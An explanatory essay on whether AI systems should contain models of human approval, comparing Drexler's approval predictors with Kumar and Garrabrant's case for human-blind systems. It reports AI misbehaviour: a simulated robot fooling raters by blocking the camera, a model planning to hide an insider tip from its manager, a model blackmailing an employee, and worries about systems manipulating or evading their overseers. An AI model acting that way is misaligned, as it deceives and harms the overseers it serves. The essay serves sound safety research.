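# Predicting human approval while keeping AI systems free of human models

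## What approval prediction and human models are, and why they conflict

An approval predictor is a machine-learning model that estimates whether, or how strongly, people would approve of an action, a plan or a product. Some proposals for safe AI use such predictors to check the output of more powerful systems before any person looks at it. Other researchers would rather keep information about human psychology out of powerful systems, because the information that lets software predict what people will accept also makes people easier to deceive.

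### AI services and the shortage of reviewers

The fullest case for approval predictors is part of a broader account of AI's future in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler describes advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), a large and growing stock of systems that each perform a bounded task, rather than one general agent that pursues goals in the world. His standard example is translation. A translation system may draw on broad knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it only turns one text into another. Developing new services is itself one of the services. Drexler argues that advances in AI let people automate human tasks step by step, and that AI research and development consists of such tasks, so AI will speed up its own development. He keeps development separate from use so that people can test a finished product before they release it.

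In Drexler's scheme, people can set the aims of basic research and monitor it from outside the loop without slowing it down, but he expects many applications that affect the human world to need extensive human involvement. If automated development produces ten times as many applications, reviewers have ten times as much to check in the same number of hours.

Software companies already face a small version of this problem. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational company about code review, the step in which a colleague reads a proposed change before it enters the product. Of the respondents who could compare, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews than before AI-assisted coding, and 22% found it easier. Falling short of the thoroughness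 they wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. Using AI to help review was not associated with less difficulty keeping up. These are self-reports from one company, with a response rate of 9%, so the percentages may not hold at other firms. But Newman and colleagues also cite a mid-sized company that ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Its review load rose along with output, and AI review largely replaced human review.

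An approval screen is an approval predictor that passes, rejects or ranks the output of another system, the generator. Reviewers are scarce, and a screen lets them spend their time on what gets through, or on doubtful cases. Drexler suggests consulting a person when the predictor indicates that people would care about a matter but their approval is uncertain.

Kumar and Garrabrant, two AI safety researchers then at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give an example in their 2019 post *Thoughts on Human Models*. An AI system has the job of designing mass transit for a new city. Its makers run it on data for an invented city, then on data for stranger invented cities, and each time it returns a reasonable-looking design with arguments, metrics and supporting evidence. They must then decide whether to build the design it proposes for the real city. Now suppose we add an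 approval screen to this example. The generator produces a thousand designs, the screen scores each one by how much the city's reviewers would like it, and the reviewers, who have time for ten, see the ten with the highest scores.

### Training an approval predictor from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two transit designs they prefer than to score a design consistently from one week to the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method based on such comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the clip that better fitted a short description of the task. They could also call the two equal or decline to compare them. A neural network learned to score clips so that differences between scores predicted the contractors' choices.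 A second network, which controlled the robot or played the game, was trained to earn high scores from the first.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians have long used to rank players from the results of their matches. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two designs, the predicted chance that a reviewer prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

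Suppose the predictor gives design A a score of 2 and design B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a reviewer prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. The penalty for the prediction, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the reviewer's choice. If the reviewer picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the reviewer picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the network to bring the two scores closer together. Over many comparisons, the gap settles where the predictions match the reviewers' choices, which is about 1 if 73% of reviewers prefer A and about 2.2 if 90% do.

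Only the difference between scores is meaningful here, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%. A high score therefore means that reviewers would prefer this design to the others, but they might still find it unacceptable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about reward models, the usual name for predictors of this kind. It describes a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons and "not an absolute measurement device". For the screen to reject designs as well as rank them, somebody has to set the pass mark separately.

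The formula also forces all preferences onto a single scale. Reviewers might prefer A to B for its price, B to C for its coverage and C to A for its speed, and no set of scores can reproduce this cycle. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this limitation by counting free parameters. The model has n−1 parameters to fit the n(n−1)/2 pairwise probabilities among n designs, so for ten designs it has nine parameters to fit 45 probabilities.

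Raters also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that each answer has a 10% chance of being random. This assumption lowers the 73% above to 71% and keeps every prediction below 95%, however wide the gap.

The method is useful for screening because the network also scores items that nobody has compared. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the experiments with human raters took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. The city's reviewers could judge a few hundred pairs of designs and let the predictor score the rest. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), learning a reward model from pairwise comparisons is still the standard approach to fitting language models to human preferences.

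### Approval and what people actually want

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot in the 2017 work that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the raters approved. OpenAI dealt with this particular case by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues for the raters.

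Kumar and Garrabrant's distinction between actual preferences and procedures for evaluating preferences describes what went wrong. Actual preferences are what people want on reflection. Evaluation procedures are stand-ins for these, such as approval, or what looks good to someone with limited information and time. The raters' actual preference was for a robot that grasps things, but they evaluated it by glancing at a short clip.

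Kumar and Garrabrant use "human models" to mean models that learn from expressions of human values (stated preferences, observed behaviour, approval) or from the processes that produce those expressions, along with models that imitate other parts of human thought or behaviour. The term is best taken broadly, to cover anything inside an AI system that represents how people think, judge or behave, whether engineers put it there or it arose as a by-product of training on human data. An approval predictor is a human model by design. It is also an evaluation procedure, however accurate it becomes. Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model is a highly accurate predictor of yes-or-no approval for descriptions of outcomes. Such a predictor could get every verdict right and still approve a bad design, because the reviewers would have approved it too.

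Goodhart's law applies to stand-ins of this kind. A measure that tracks something people want tends to stop tracking it once they select for the measure itself. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to teaching to the test. When pupils study past papers instead of the material, their marks increasingly reflect skill at passing tests rather than knowledge of the material. Academic publishing may be a current example. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers of scientific papers long treated clear prose as a sign of clear thought, that this did little harm while good prose was hard to produce, and that generative AI has now ended the correlation.

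In the transit example, suppose that a design's score is the sum of its real quality and its surface appeal, and that these vary independently and by the same amount across the thousand designs. A design that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better and 2 points more appealing. The top ten are better than the rest, but the screen has selected for appeal as strongly as for quality. If both follow a bell curve and appeal has twice the spread of quality, a design that scores 4 points above average is on average only 0.8 points better. These figures assume that the generator produces designs at random. Selection pressure, the push towards high-scoring outputs that comes from filtering, ranking or training on a score, does more damage when the generator can improve appeal directly, since a good-looking bad design may be easier to compose than a good one.

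How far a generator is in a position to do that depends on how much information it holds about its judges. Mutual information puts a number on this. It measures how much, on average, observing one quantity tells an observer about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here p(x,y) is the probability that X takes the value x and Y takes the value y, and p(x) and p(y) are the separate probabilities of each. If X and Y are independent, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm and the sum are both 0. Suppose Y is the reviewers' verdict, X is a forecast of that verdict computed inside the generator, and the reviewers approve half of all designs. A forecast no better than a coin toss shares 0 bits with the verdict. A forecast that is right 90% of the time, and errs equally often in both directions, shares 0.53 bits, and a perfect one shares 1 bit.

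Kumar and Garrabrant apply the idea to a system's outputs and the human judgement that audits them. They argue that a human model raises the mutual information between the two, which makes the audit less independent. But a generator built only on knowledge of sound engineering would also produce designs that correlate with approval, provided the reviewers can recognise sound engineering. The worrying dependence is what remains among designs of equal real quality, because it comes from the reviewers' tastes and mistakes.

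### Where the conflict comes from

Suppose one of the thousand designs has a central interchange that jams whenever two trains run late, and the only sign of this is a table in an appendix. The reviewers have an afternoon for each design, so they don't reach the appendix, and they approve it. The predictor trains on that verdict. If it gives the design a low score, training treats the score as a mistake and pushes it up. So the better the predictor matches the reviewers, the more fully it captures what they notice, what they miss and which arguments they accept.

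The same software that screens designs for the city can help someone get a bad design approved, such as a contractor who owns land at the wrong end of the city or an AI system whose training has gone wrong. The contractor needs to know which flaws the reviewers overlook and what kind of presentation wins them over, and anyone who can query a good approval predictor can learn both. The contractor enters variants of the bad design and keeps the one that scores highest.

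Better judges reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. If the city trains its predictor on the verdicts of engineers who spend a month on each design, the jammed interchange gets a low score, and approval moves closer to actual preferences. But month-long reviews are slow and expensive, which is why the city wanted a predictor. The engineers will also consistently miss some flaws, and the predictor will copy those errors.

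A human model can lead to deception only when combined with an objective that a bad design would serve and a way of searching for designs that exploit the model. Much of the disagreement is about whether developers can reliably keep these three things apart. Drexler wants to build strong approval predictors and use them to guide and constrain other AI services. He lists urban transport among the tasks for which broad knowledge is in itself harmless. Kumar and Garrabrant want more work on human-blind systems, which contain as little information about people as possible, so that human judgement remains an independent check on what they produce. A third position accepts that useful systems will model people and relies on human oversight of how those systems reason. The compromise keeps the generator human-blind and puts the human model in a separate, isolated approval screen. Isolation means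 limiting the screen's inputs, outputs, memory and permitted uses so that its human model does not reach other systems.

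## The case for building strong models of human approval

The people who order a transit system can specify a budget, a number of stations and an opening date, but they can't list everything they would object to in a finished plan. Drexler thinks explicit rules and direct instructions are inadequate when avoiding bad behaviour requires a broad understanding of human preferences. He wants a learned model of approval and disapproval to fill in what the instructions leave out. He suggests that even a limited model could supply common-sense defaults for long-term plans and immediate actions.

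### Learning approval by reading

The comparison method needs people to judge pairs of items, but Drexler points to a much larger stock of existing judgements. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who remarked that AI systems can learn patterns of approval by reading as well as by watching, since nearly all writing describes what people do and what others think of it. Russell makes a similar point in a Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). He says that books, films and the web can teach machines what people value: "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why".

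In the same interview Russell describes inverse reinforcement learning, a way to learn values from behaviour alone. The software watches what someone does and works out which goal would explain it. If a domestic robot sees its owner crawl out of bed, grind something brown in a noisy machine and end up happy, it should infer that the owner values coffee in the morning. But the robot has to guess which parts of the routine the owner wanted and which, like the noise, the owner only tolerated. Written sources often settle such questions. An advice column describes a situation and gives a verdict, and a court record usually adds reasons.

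Drexler's list of sources runs from news, history and legal codes to sitcoms, social media and moral philosophy. It also includes science fiction, which may help with plans for things nobody has done yet. To cover cases that the existing material misses, he proposes a crowd-sourcing system in which participants try to cause wrong predictions, each of which becomes a training example.

Text from millions of authors also contains their disagreements. In a piece for the website Edge, Russell describes people as inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, with values that vary by region. He adds that nobody yet understands how much more harm small errors in machines' learned values might do as the machines get better at making decisions. In a 2018 talk, Drexler describes a predictor that could represent some of this disagreement. Given a situation or an action, it estimates whether people care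 about it and, if they do, whether the consensus is that the result would be good or bad, or whether opinion is strongly mixed.

Language models have since learned a good deal about approval from text. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 settings to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. A sample of 555 people in the United States each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario. Its estimates explained 89% of the variance in the averages and were closer to them than any participant's ratings were. Of three later models, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet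 4 than 96.0%.

The comparison favours the models, because the researchers asked the models to predict an average but asked the participants for their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who judge appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared norm. This is only partly convincing, since someone who sees nothing wrong with eating on a bus may still know that other passengers object to it.

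The errors matter more for a screen. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, while people rated it 6.43, and it rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.02, while people rated it 7.72. Strimling and colleagues found that errors were correlated across models, so a city that used several companies' models would still get some of the same wrong answers. An average also hides disagreement. A score of 4.5 can mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half the raters chose 0 and half chose 9, and Drexler's predictor would have to tell these apart. Models also have far more text to learn from about behaviour on buses than about new transit designs.

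### Broad knowledge in a bounded task

A predictor that learns from all this material will contain a lot of information about people, but Drexler argues that this need not make it dangerous. Developers can restrict a system by limiting the information it contains or by training it hard on one task. He cites translation systems as evidence that the second method can work without the first.

He supports this with Google's translation systems of 2016 and 2017. Google trained one design on tens of millions of sentence pairs. With little change, the same design handled 12 language pairs in a single network of 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). This network came close to the best systems built for one pair. Inside it, sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns of numbers whatever language they came from. So the network had developed something like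 a representation of meaning, but it still did nothing except translate. The examples and the scoring method defined its task, without anyone having to write a formal definition of translation.

An approval predictor is bounded in the same way, since it takes a description of an action and returns an estimate. But the analogy doesn't cover what people do with its estimates. A translation mostly goes to a reader who wanted that text, while an approval estimate helps decide which plans go ahead. Drexler calls it an open question how many tasks resemble translation in this respect. He warns that similar understanding, applied to unconstrained profit-seeking by autonomous corporations, could create enormous risks. He also expects developers to let expertise overlap between fields wherever that improves performance, so translation is no evidence that knowledge about people will stay inside one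 component.

### Defaults, constraints and questions

In a design system, predicted approval would supply features nobody thought to request. If the city's brief omits platform lighting but the predictor estimates that people would want it, the design includes it by default. Predicted disapproval would act as either a hard constraint, which removes any design that runs a line through a cemetery, or a soft one, which lowers its score. Drexler adds that a model of approval implies a model of what people regard as significant. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed systems that minimise their important side effects, and such a model would help them rank felling an old oak as more important than moving a paving stone.

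The predictor can also show when to ask a person. Drexler expects even a poor model of what people approve of to contain a more reliable model of what concerns them. For example, predicting that residents will care about losing their market hall is easier than predicting whether they would accept a station in exchange. Each answer from a person becomes training data, so other cities that use the system may not need to ask again. This saves reviewers' time, but they won't be consulted when the predictor is confident and wrong.

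Drexler's largest example, medical research, comes from a paper by Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, who imagines a superintelligent system told to cure cancer. The instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler replies that people are unlikely to hand all cancer research to one system. Many systems would develop techniques, run experiments, model biology and compare proposals, and people would oversee the sensitive parts, as laws and institutional rules already require. Approval models would direct the reviewers' limited attention to the parts of a research plan that people are likely to care about. The models could do this without a complete theory of human welfare.

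### Approving of an event and predicting it

Drexler separates two predictions that a screen can easily run together. One is whether an event will happen, and the other is whether people would approve if it did. Judging a plan takes both:

$$\text{approval of the plan's results} = \sum_{o} P(o \mid \text{plan})\,A(o)$$

Here o is a possible outcome, P(o | plan) is the chance that the plan leads to o, and A(o) is the share of people who would approve of o. The approval model supplies A(o), but the probabilities have to come from another source, such as an engineering simulation.

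Suppose the transit design with the flawed central interchange has a 60% chance of jamming, and that 90% of residents would approve of a system that runs well and 5% would approve of one that jams. Expected approval is then 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.39. If the simulation overlooks the flaw, the screen gives 0.90. A better approval model would give the same answer, because the error is in the simulation.

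Drexler accepts that approval models may fail to reflect unpredictable, unintended consequences, but says they may still be effective on consequences that a plan predicts and intends. These include the consequences of perverse plans, which satisfy the wording of a request in a way nobody wants. If the city asks for fewer delays and a plan achieves this by cancelling most of the trains, the objectionable part is in the plan, so almost any approval model would reject it. Many familiar stories about AI disasters involve such plans. In his talk, Drexler recalls Shane Legg of DeepMind remarking that these stories assume superintelligence without common sense.

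The screen can still miss harm from flaws that nobody foresees and from flaws that a planner foresees but leaves out of the forecast. Drexler's pairing of "predicted" with "intended" doesn't cover the second kind. A contractor who wants a bad design built may predict the jams quite accurately but submit a forecast without them. The approval model can't correct for that, so the forecast has to come from someone with no stake in the plan.

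### Advice scored on the condition that people take it

Drexler also considers what the system that writes the plans should aim for. Human advisers often shape their advice to get the result they want, and a very capable AI adviser could do this well. He expects it, at the least, to distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks so that fallible clients choose the supposedly best policy. He proposes optimising advice for the results it would have if the client followed it, regardless of whether the client will.

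Suppose an adviser has two options for the city. Option A is worth 10 if the city adopts it, but has only a 0.3 chance of being accepted. Option B is worth 6 and has a 0.9 chance. A refusal is worth 0. An adviser optimised for results recommends B, because its expected value is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, compared with 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 for A. An adviser following Drexler's conditional rule ignores the chance of acceptance and recommends A, because it is worth more if adopted.

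The rule matters most for how the adviser presents its advice. Suppose a slick, one-sided presentation would raise the chance that the client accepts A from 0.3 to 0.9. If training scores the adviser on results, the presentation raises A's score from 3.0 to 9.0, so training rewards it. Under the conditional rule, A scores 10 with or without the presentation, so the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client. Drexler's reason is that the expected value of an outcome, given an action, doesn't depend on how likely the action is.

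The rule has a price if the adviser makes only one recommendation. The city can then expect 3.0 from A, when it could have expected 5.4 from B. Drexler would have the adviser offer a set of options, each with its projected costs, benefits and risks. That more than recovers the loss in this example. If the city takes A whenever it would accept A, and otherwise takes B if it would accept B, the expected result is between 6.6 and 7.2, depending on how far the two acceptances overlap. (This assumes that seeing both options doesn't change what the city would accept.)

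Drexler's reason also depends on how the advice is scored. An adviser scored on the average result among clients who accept can still gain by influencing who accepts. Suppose a plan is worth 10 to rich cities and 2 to poor ones, and there are equally many of each. If every city adopts it, the average result is 6. If the adviser words the plan so that poor cities turn it down, the average among the cities that adopt it rises to 10, although the poor cities lose the 2 they would have gained. Developers can remove this incentive by scoring the advice on what it would do for every client, including those who refuse. But nobody observes what the advice would have done for clients who refused, so that score has to rely on a forecast.

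### How ranking by approval brings acceptance back

An approval screen can undo the conditional rule. Suppose the adviser follows the rule and passes all its options to a screen that ranks them by predicted approval. A new option, C, is worth 1, changes little, comes with attractive pictures and has a 0.95 chance of acceptance.

| Option | Value if adopted | Chance of acceptance | Expected result |
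|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| B | 6 | 0.90 | 5.40 |
| C | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The conditional rule uses the first column and picks A. Optimising for results uses the last column and picks B. A screen that ranks by the chance of acceptance uses the middle column and picks C, which is the worst of the three on the other two measures. In this case the screen does more harm than the results-based scoring that Drexler warns against, because that scoring gives some weight to value.

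Whether a real screen behaves like this depends on what its predictor scores. The predictor might estimate whether residents would approve of a described outcome, such as a city with shorter commutes, higher fares and no market hall. That approval belongs in the value column, because a transit system is worse if residents would hate living with it. Or the predictor might estimate the chance of acceptance, which is the chance that reviewers would sign off after reading a particular proposal. A predictor trained on reviewers' past verdicts learns mostly the chance of acceptance, because the reviewers saw the proposals as written.

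To bring the predictor's scores closer to approval of outcomes, the city could have someone other than the author restate each proposal in a standard format before it is scored. Drexler, discussing medical research, suggests systems that describe research proposals in terms of their anticipated consequences for people, and such systems could do the restating. The city could also test the predictor by giving it a plain and a polished account of the same design, since any difference between the two scores comes from the presentation.

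A predictor can pass this test and still approve bad designs. If the standard format has no entry for what happens when trains run late, the predictor gets no information about the jammed interchange, even if the wording is neutral. The format removes the reward for persuasive writing, but there is still a reward for designs whose faults it doesn't cover.

Most of Drexler's uses for approval models don't involve ranking, and a screen that can only reject proposals puts less optimization pressure on the model than a search for the highest score. But the design systems he describes repeatedly generate candidates, simulate them and score them against objectives and constraints, including constraints that are "tacit and general". If an approval model supplies a soft constraint, which is a term in that score, the search will favour designs that do well on that term, whether people would like the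 outcome or only the description. So his case needs some way to separate outcome from presentation, in addition to the conditional rule.

### Seductive services and the arrival of language models

Drexler doesn't assume developers will follow his rule. If companies compete and measure success by demand for their systems' output, he expects the market to favour advice that appeals to people over advice that helps them. He compares this with news that spreads regardless of truth and food that stimulates appetite regardless of health. When he wrote in 2019, AI systems were already making games more addictive and filter bubbles more comfortable, and he saw enormous scope for later systems to "please the people they harm". He says such services raise questions of values and policy that may be intractable. He also thinks effective countermeasures will probably need AI-enabled communication that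 itself influences large audiences.

These warnings apply to the approval models themselves. Drexler says in his talk that advanced AI is very unlikely to arrive without predictors of human concerns, because people want the same underlying technology for selling products and for political "brainwashing". Safety researchers therefore have good reason to use these predictors, since holding back wouldn't stop others from building them, but that is no reason to connect them to every powerful system. Because of this demand, the best-funded versions may come from companies trying to get people to say yes.

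Four years after the report, Drexler reviewed how well it had held up against language models. He judged that his forecast about approval models had come true, since language models provide them and developers can improve and apply them. A system that at least tries to serve people could consult such a model and conclude that it should not turn the world into paperclips or make people happy by forced brain surgery. He added that most AI nightmare scenarios involve felonies, so consulting the law would also help.

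Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but found that one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. This is a serious change for approval screening, because the same model can now predict what reviewers will like and write the proposal they will read. He still thought that a system with broad knowledge could focus on one task, and that developers could adapt general models to narrow roles, but he called the resulting focus "flawed, but bounded". He also conceded that general-purpose agents looked easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. He warned that language models, which can imitate many kinds of human character, could readily attempt the worst behaviour that people fear from AI agents.

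He left his argument about advice unchanged and wrote that the scenarios it considers had not yet occurred. That claim is doubtful because developers were already training language models on people's comparisons of their answers. A rater who compares two pieces of advice usually sees the text and not the result of following it, so this training rewards advice for being acceptable to the rater. The conditional rule tries to remove that incentive.

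## The case for keeping human models out of powerful systems

Drexler's conditional rule removes an AI adviser's reward for pleasing people. Kumar and Garrabrant would rather withhold the information about people that an AI needs to please them, so that a system whose training goes wrong has less to exploit.

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that human models make human review a less independent check, and they give five other reasons for caution. Three concern bugs, which they define as any difference between the system developers intended and the one they built, whether caused by a coding mistake or by confusion about the theory. They picture possible systems arranged by how closely they resemble the intended design. Developers may well build a near neighbour by accident, so the near neighbours should be safe too. The other two reasons rest on the chance that a detailed model of a person will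 share some of a person's properties.

Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that could match people at most intellectual work. An approval predictor, by contrast, only returns a score, so its bugs do harm mainly through the systems that use its scores.

### A reward with the wrong sign

Developers might try to build an AI system for a bounded task and fail so badly that it pursues some objective without limit. In that case, Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer the objective to be something abstract, such as solving puzzles. Their toy example is a sign error that reverses the system's objective. A puzzle solver would then avoid solving puzzles, while a system built to make people happy would make them miserable.

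OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports a real sign error. Researchers were training a language model with 774 million parameters to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. They used a version of Christiano and colleagues' method. Labelers chose the best of four continuations, and training deducted a penalty from the language model's reward when it strayed from the text that the original model would have written. With ideal training, the chance of a continuation y becomes

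$$\pi(y) \propto \rho(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here ρ(y) is the original model's chance of writing y, r(y) is the reward for it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

A change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, presumably because the reward included a penalty for departing from ordinary language, which would have become a bonus. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled out and the model kept writing natural language while training pushed it toward the lowest ratings. OpenAI had told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. OpenAI suggests that an equivalent of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a worker halt the production line, could have let any labeler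 stop the run.

To see how the formula does this, suppose (with invented numbers) that the original model's continuations are happy 30% of the time, neutral 69.9% and explicit 0.1%, with rewards of 2, 0 and −8. With β set to 1, correct training raises the happy share to about 76% and almost eliminates explicit text. If the sign of r(y) is reversed, training instead raises the explicit share to about 80%. The more strongly labelers object to something, the more of it the reversed training produces.

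The incident supports Kumar and Garrabrant's mechanism, because the model could find what people least wanted only by using a record of it. But a system without a human model can still fail this way. Software that searches for molecules with low toxicity need not contain any information about people's opinions, and it would search for poisons if the sign of its objective were reversed. The danger comes from an objective that tracks something people care about, and a human model is only one way to get such an objective.

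An approval predictor with a reversed sign does nothing by itself. If a screen used it to choose ten of the thousand transit designs, the reviewers would receive the ten worst and would probably notice within minutes. Using the scores to train another system, as OpenAI did, is more dangerous because training can change that system a great deal before anyone looks at the results. Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that, whatever the risk of a catastrophic bug, the very worst outcomes seem more likely in a system trained with human models, because those outcomes depend on information about people. They don't claim that human models make bugs more common.

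### Manipulation and threats

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that an AI system with a good psychological model of its operators could predict their mistakes, the loopholes they will overlook and their reactions to its behaviour. This would make it much easier for the AI to break into secured systems, hide its activity or manipulate people outright. They consider human modelling "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small error could cause a system designed to understand its operators to exploit them.

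In 2019 this was a conjecture about future systems. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) summarises some of the evidence since then. Language models can deceive when instructed to, and there is evidence that they sometimes do so without instruction. In one experiment, researchers had a model manage a stock portfolio, pressured it with an email about the company's poor results, and gave it an insider tip. When they later asked it to report to its manager, its written reasoning sometimes included a plan to conceal the tip. In another fictional scenario, a model read an email revealing an employee's affair with a colleague and blackmailed the employee.

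Both cases depended on information about people. The model that managed the portfolio had to represent insider trading as something a manager would object to, and blackmail works only on someone with something to hide. But the language models in such experiments have all learned from human writing, so the experiments have no system without a human model for comparison and can't show how much deception removing that model would prevent.

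An approval predictor only forecasts how people will react, so the argument applies more to any system that can use its scores to search for manipulative outputs than to the predictor.

Threats are a problem even if developers encode human values correctly. Suppose an AI system runs a city's transport budget and gives great weight to passengers' safety. A criminal who can tamper with the signals could threaten to cause a crash unless the system pays, and the system would have a reason to pay because its objective includes passengers' safety. Kumar and Garrabrant treat this as a bug in the form of inadequate security, and don't estimate how likely such threats are. But a criminal can threaten anyone who cares about anything, even without a bug. Threatening an approval predictor would be pointless because it has nothing to hand over, though a criminal could still use a stolen copy to predict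 which threats people would find worst.

### Minds and agents inside a predictor

Some computations may produce beings that matter morally, for example because they feel pain or pleasure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime". Kumar and Garrabrant think a system that models people is more likely to create such beings, because a model of a person may share the properties that make people matter morally. They do not estimate the probability.

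This argument applies directly to an approval predictor, even though the predictor takes no actions, because the harm would be in the computation. How seriously to take it depends on how the predictor works. Few people would worry about the networks that Christiano and colleagues trained, which turned a clip of a second or two into a number. The worry would be harder to dismiss if a predictor reproduced a reviewer's whole afternoon with a transit design, including the boredom and irritation, and did this for each of the thousand designs it had to score.

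Kumar and Garrabrant's last argument is that a system trained to predict people might end up with goals of its own. People pursue goals, and one way to predict what they will do is to work out what would serve those goals. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) similarly argues that a world model that can identify the best action for an agent in a given situation probably has to run some kind of optimisation to do so. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a search for a program that predicts goal-directed reasoners will include programs that are themselves goal-directed reasoners, and it might settle on one whose goals differ from its developers'. If an approval predictor were such a program, it might score designs accurately during testing and later favour the ones that suited its own goals. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this only slightly more likely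 in a system built to predict human preferences well.

### Telling physics from people

The 2019 arguments that apply directly to an approval predictor are also the most speculative. Garrabrant has since made a different argument, which doesn't depend on simulated minds, in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is an edited transcript of that conversation. In it, Garrabrant said the 2019 post had left out what he now thought was the strongest reason to avoid human models.

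Garrabrant thought that 20 years of serious effort might teach people to inspect a superintelligent system's internal workings and distinguish its thinking about physics from its thinking about humans. He saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models people for a legitimate purpose from one that models them to manipulate them. This was now the main sense in which he called modelling and manipulation "close", although he also thought that a system might slip from one to the other. He would therefore keep the system from modelling people at all, since overseers would have some chance of detecting whether it did.

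Suppose overseers check 10,000 steps of a system's reasoning, five of which are attempts at manipulation. Their detector flags every step that concerns people and mistakenly flags one in a thousand of the others. If the system has no legitimate reason to model people, the detector flags about 15 steps, and a third of them are manipulation. If another 5,000 steps legitimately concern what reviewers think, the detector flags about 5,000, and only one in a thousand of those is manipulation. The overseers would then need to detect the purpose of a step as well as its subject, and Garrabrant doubts they could.

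Even a good detector of what a system is thinking about would be hard to build. Garrabrant suggested looking for something like the mutual information between a system's internals and facts about people, though he thought this was intractable to compute and that nobody had yet invented the right concept. He compared the task to preventing racial bias in credit scoring, where developers can test whether they can predict an applicant's race from a network's last layer, then train the network until they can't. He wanted to do the same for thinking about people, but "much better than that".

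This method can't help with an approval predictor, because everything the predictor is meant to do concerns people. It might still help with the generator, provided the generator gains nothing by modeling its reviewers.

The argument also counts against some kinds of human supervision. In iterated distillation and amplification, a training method that Christiano proposed, AI systems learn from human experts who have AI helpers. People also give feedback on how the system reasons. Garrabrant argued that this brings in information about the people who give it, even if the task is pure physics. Feedback on results alone can avoid this, since a computer can check many results without a person. Shah accepted the point, although he still preferred human oversight and expected it to prevent manipulation. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system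 by ten, a number he said he had made up, but add about 1% in a sales or marketing system.

Garrabrant gave a moderate probability that systems which don't model people are significantly easier to make safe, and a small but non-negligible probability that such systems would be enough to "save the world". He conceded that they carry their own risk. A system that can't learn how to reason from people has to find a way by trial and error, something like evolution, and the result may be too alien for overseers to follow. He wasn't sure which risk was greater, so he wanted researchers to work on both.

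### The behaviorist genie

Before either of these discussions, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had described a "behaviorist genie" in Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*. "Genie" is Bostrom's term for an AI system that carries out limited tasks for its user. A behaviorist genie models minds only in ways that its developers have put on an approved list. It may understand physical objects and technology as well as it can, but it must not build detailed models of its programmers, other people, other AI systems or, possibly, itself. The name refers to behaviourist psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided describing what goes on inside people's heads.

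Yudkowsky hoped this restriction would reduce several dangers at once. It would make mind crime less likely and make it harder for the genie to deceive its programmers or redesign itself to be more capable. It would also stop the genie from modelling hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe, which he thought might be able to influence a system that modelled them. The approved list could still include models of people that are too simple to be sentient, and perhaps a more detailed model of what the programmers intend, as long as the genie couldn't use it to manipulate them.

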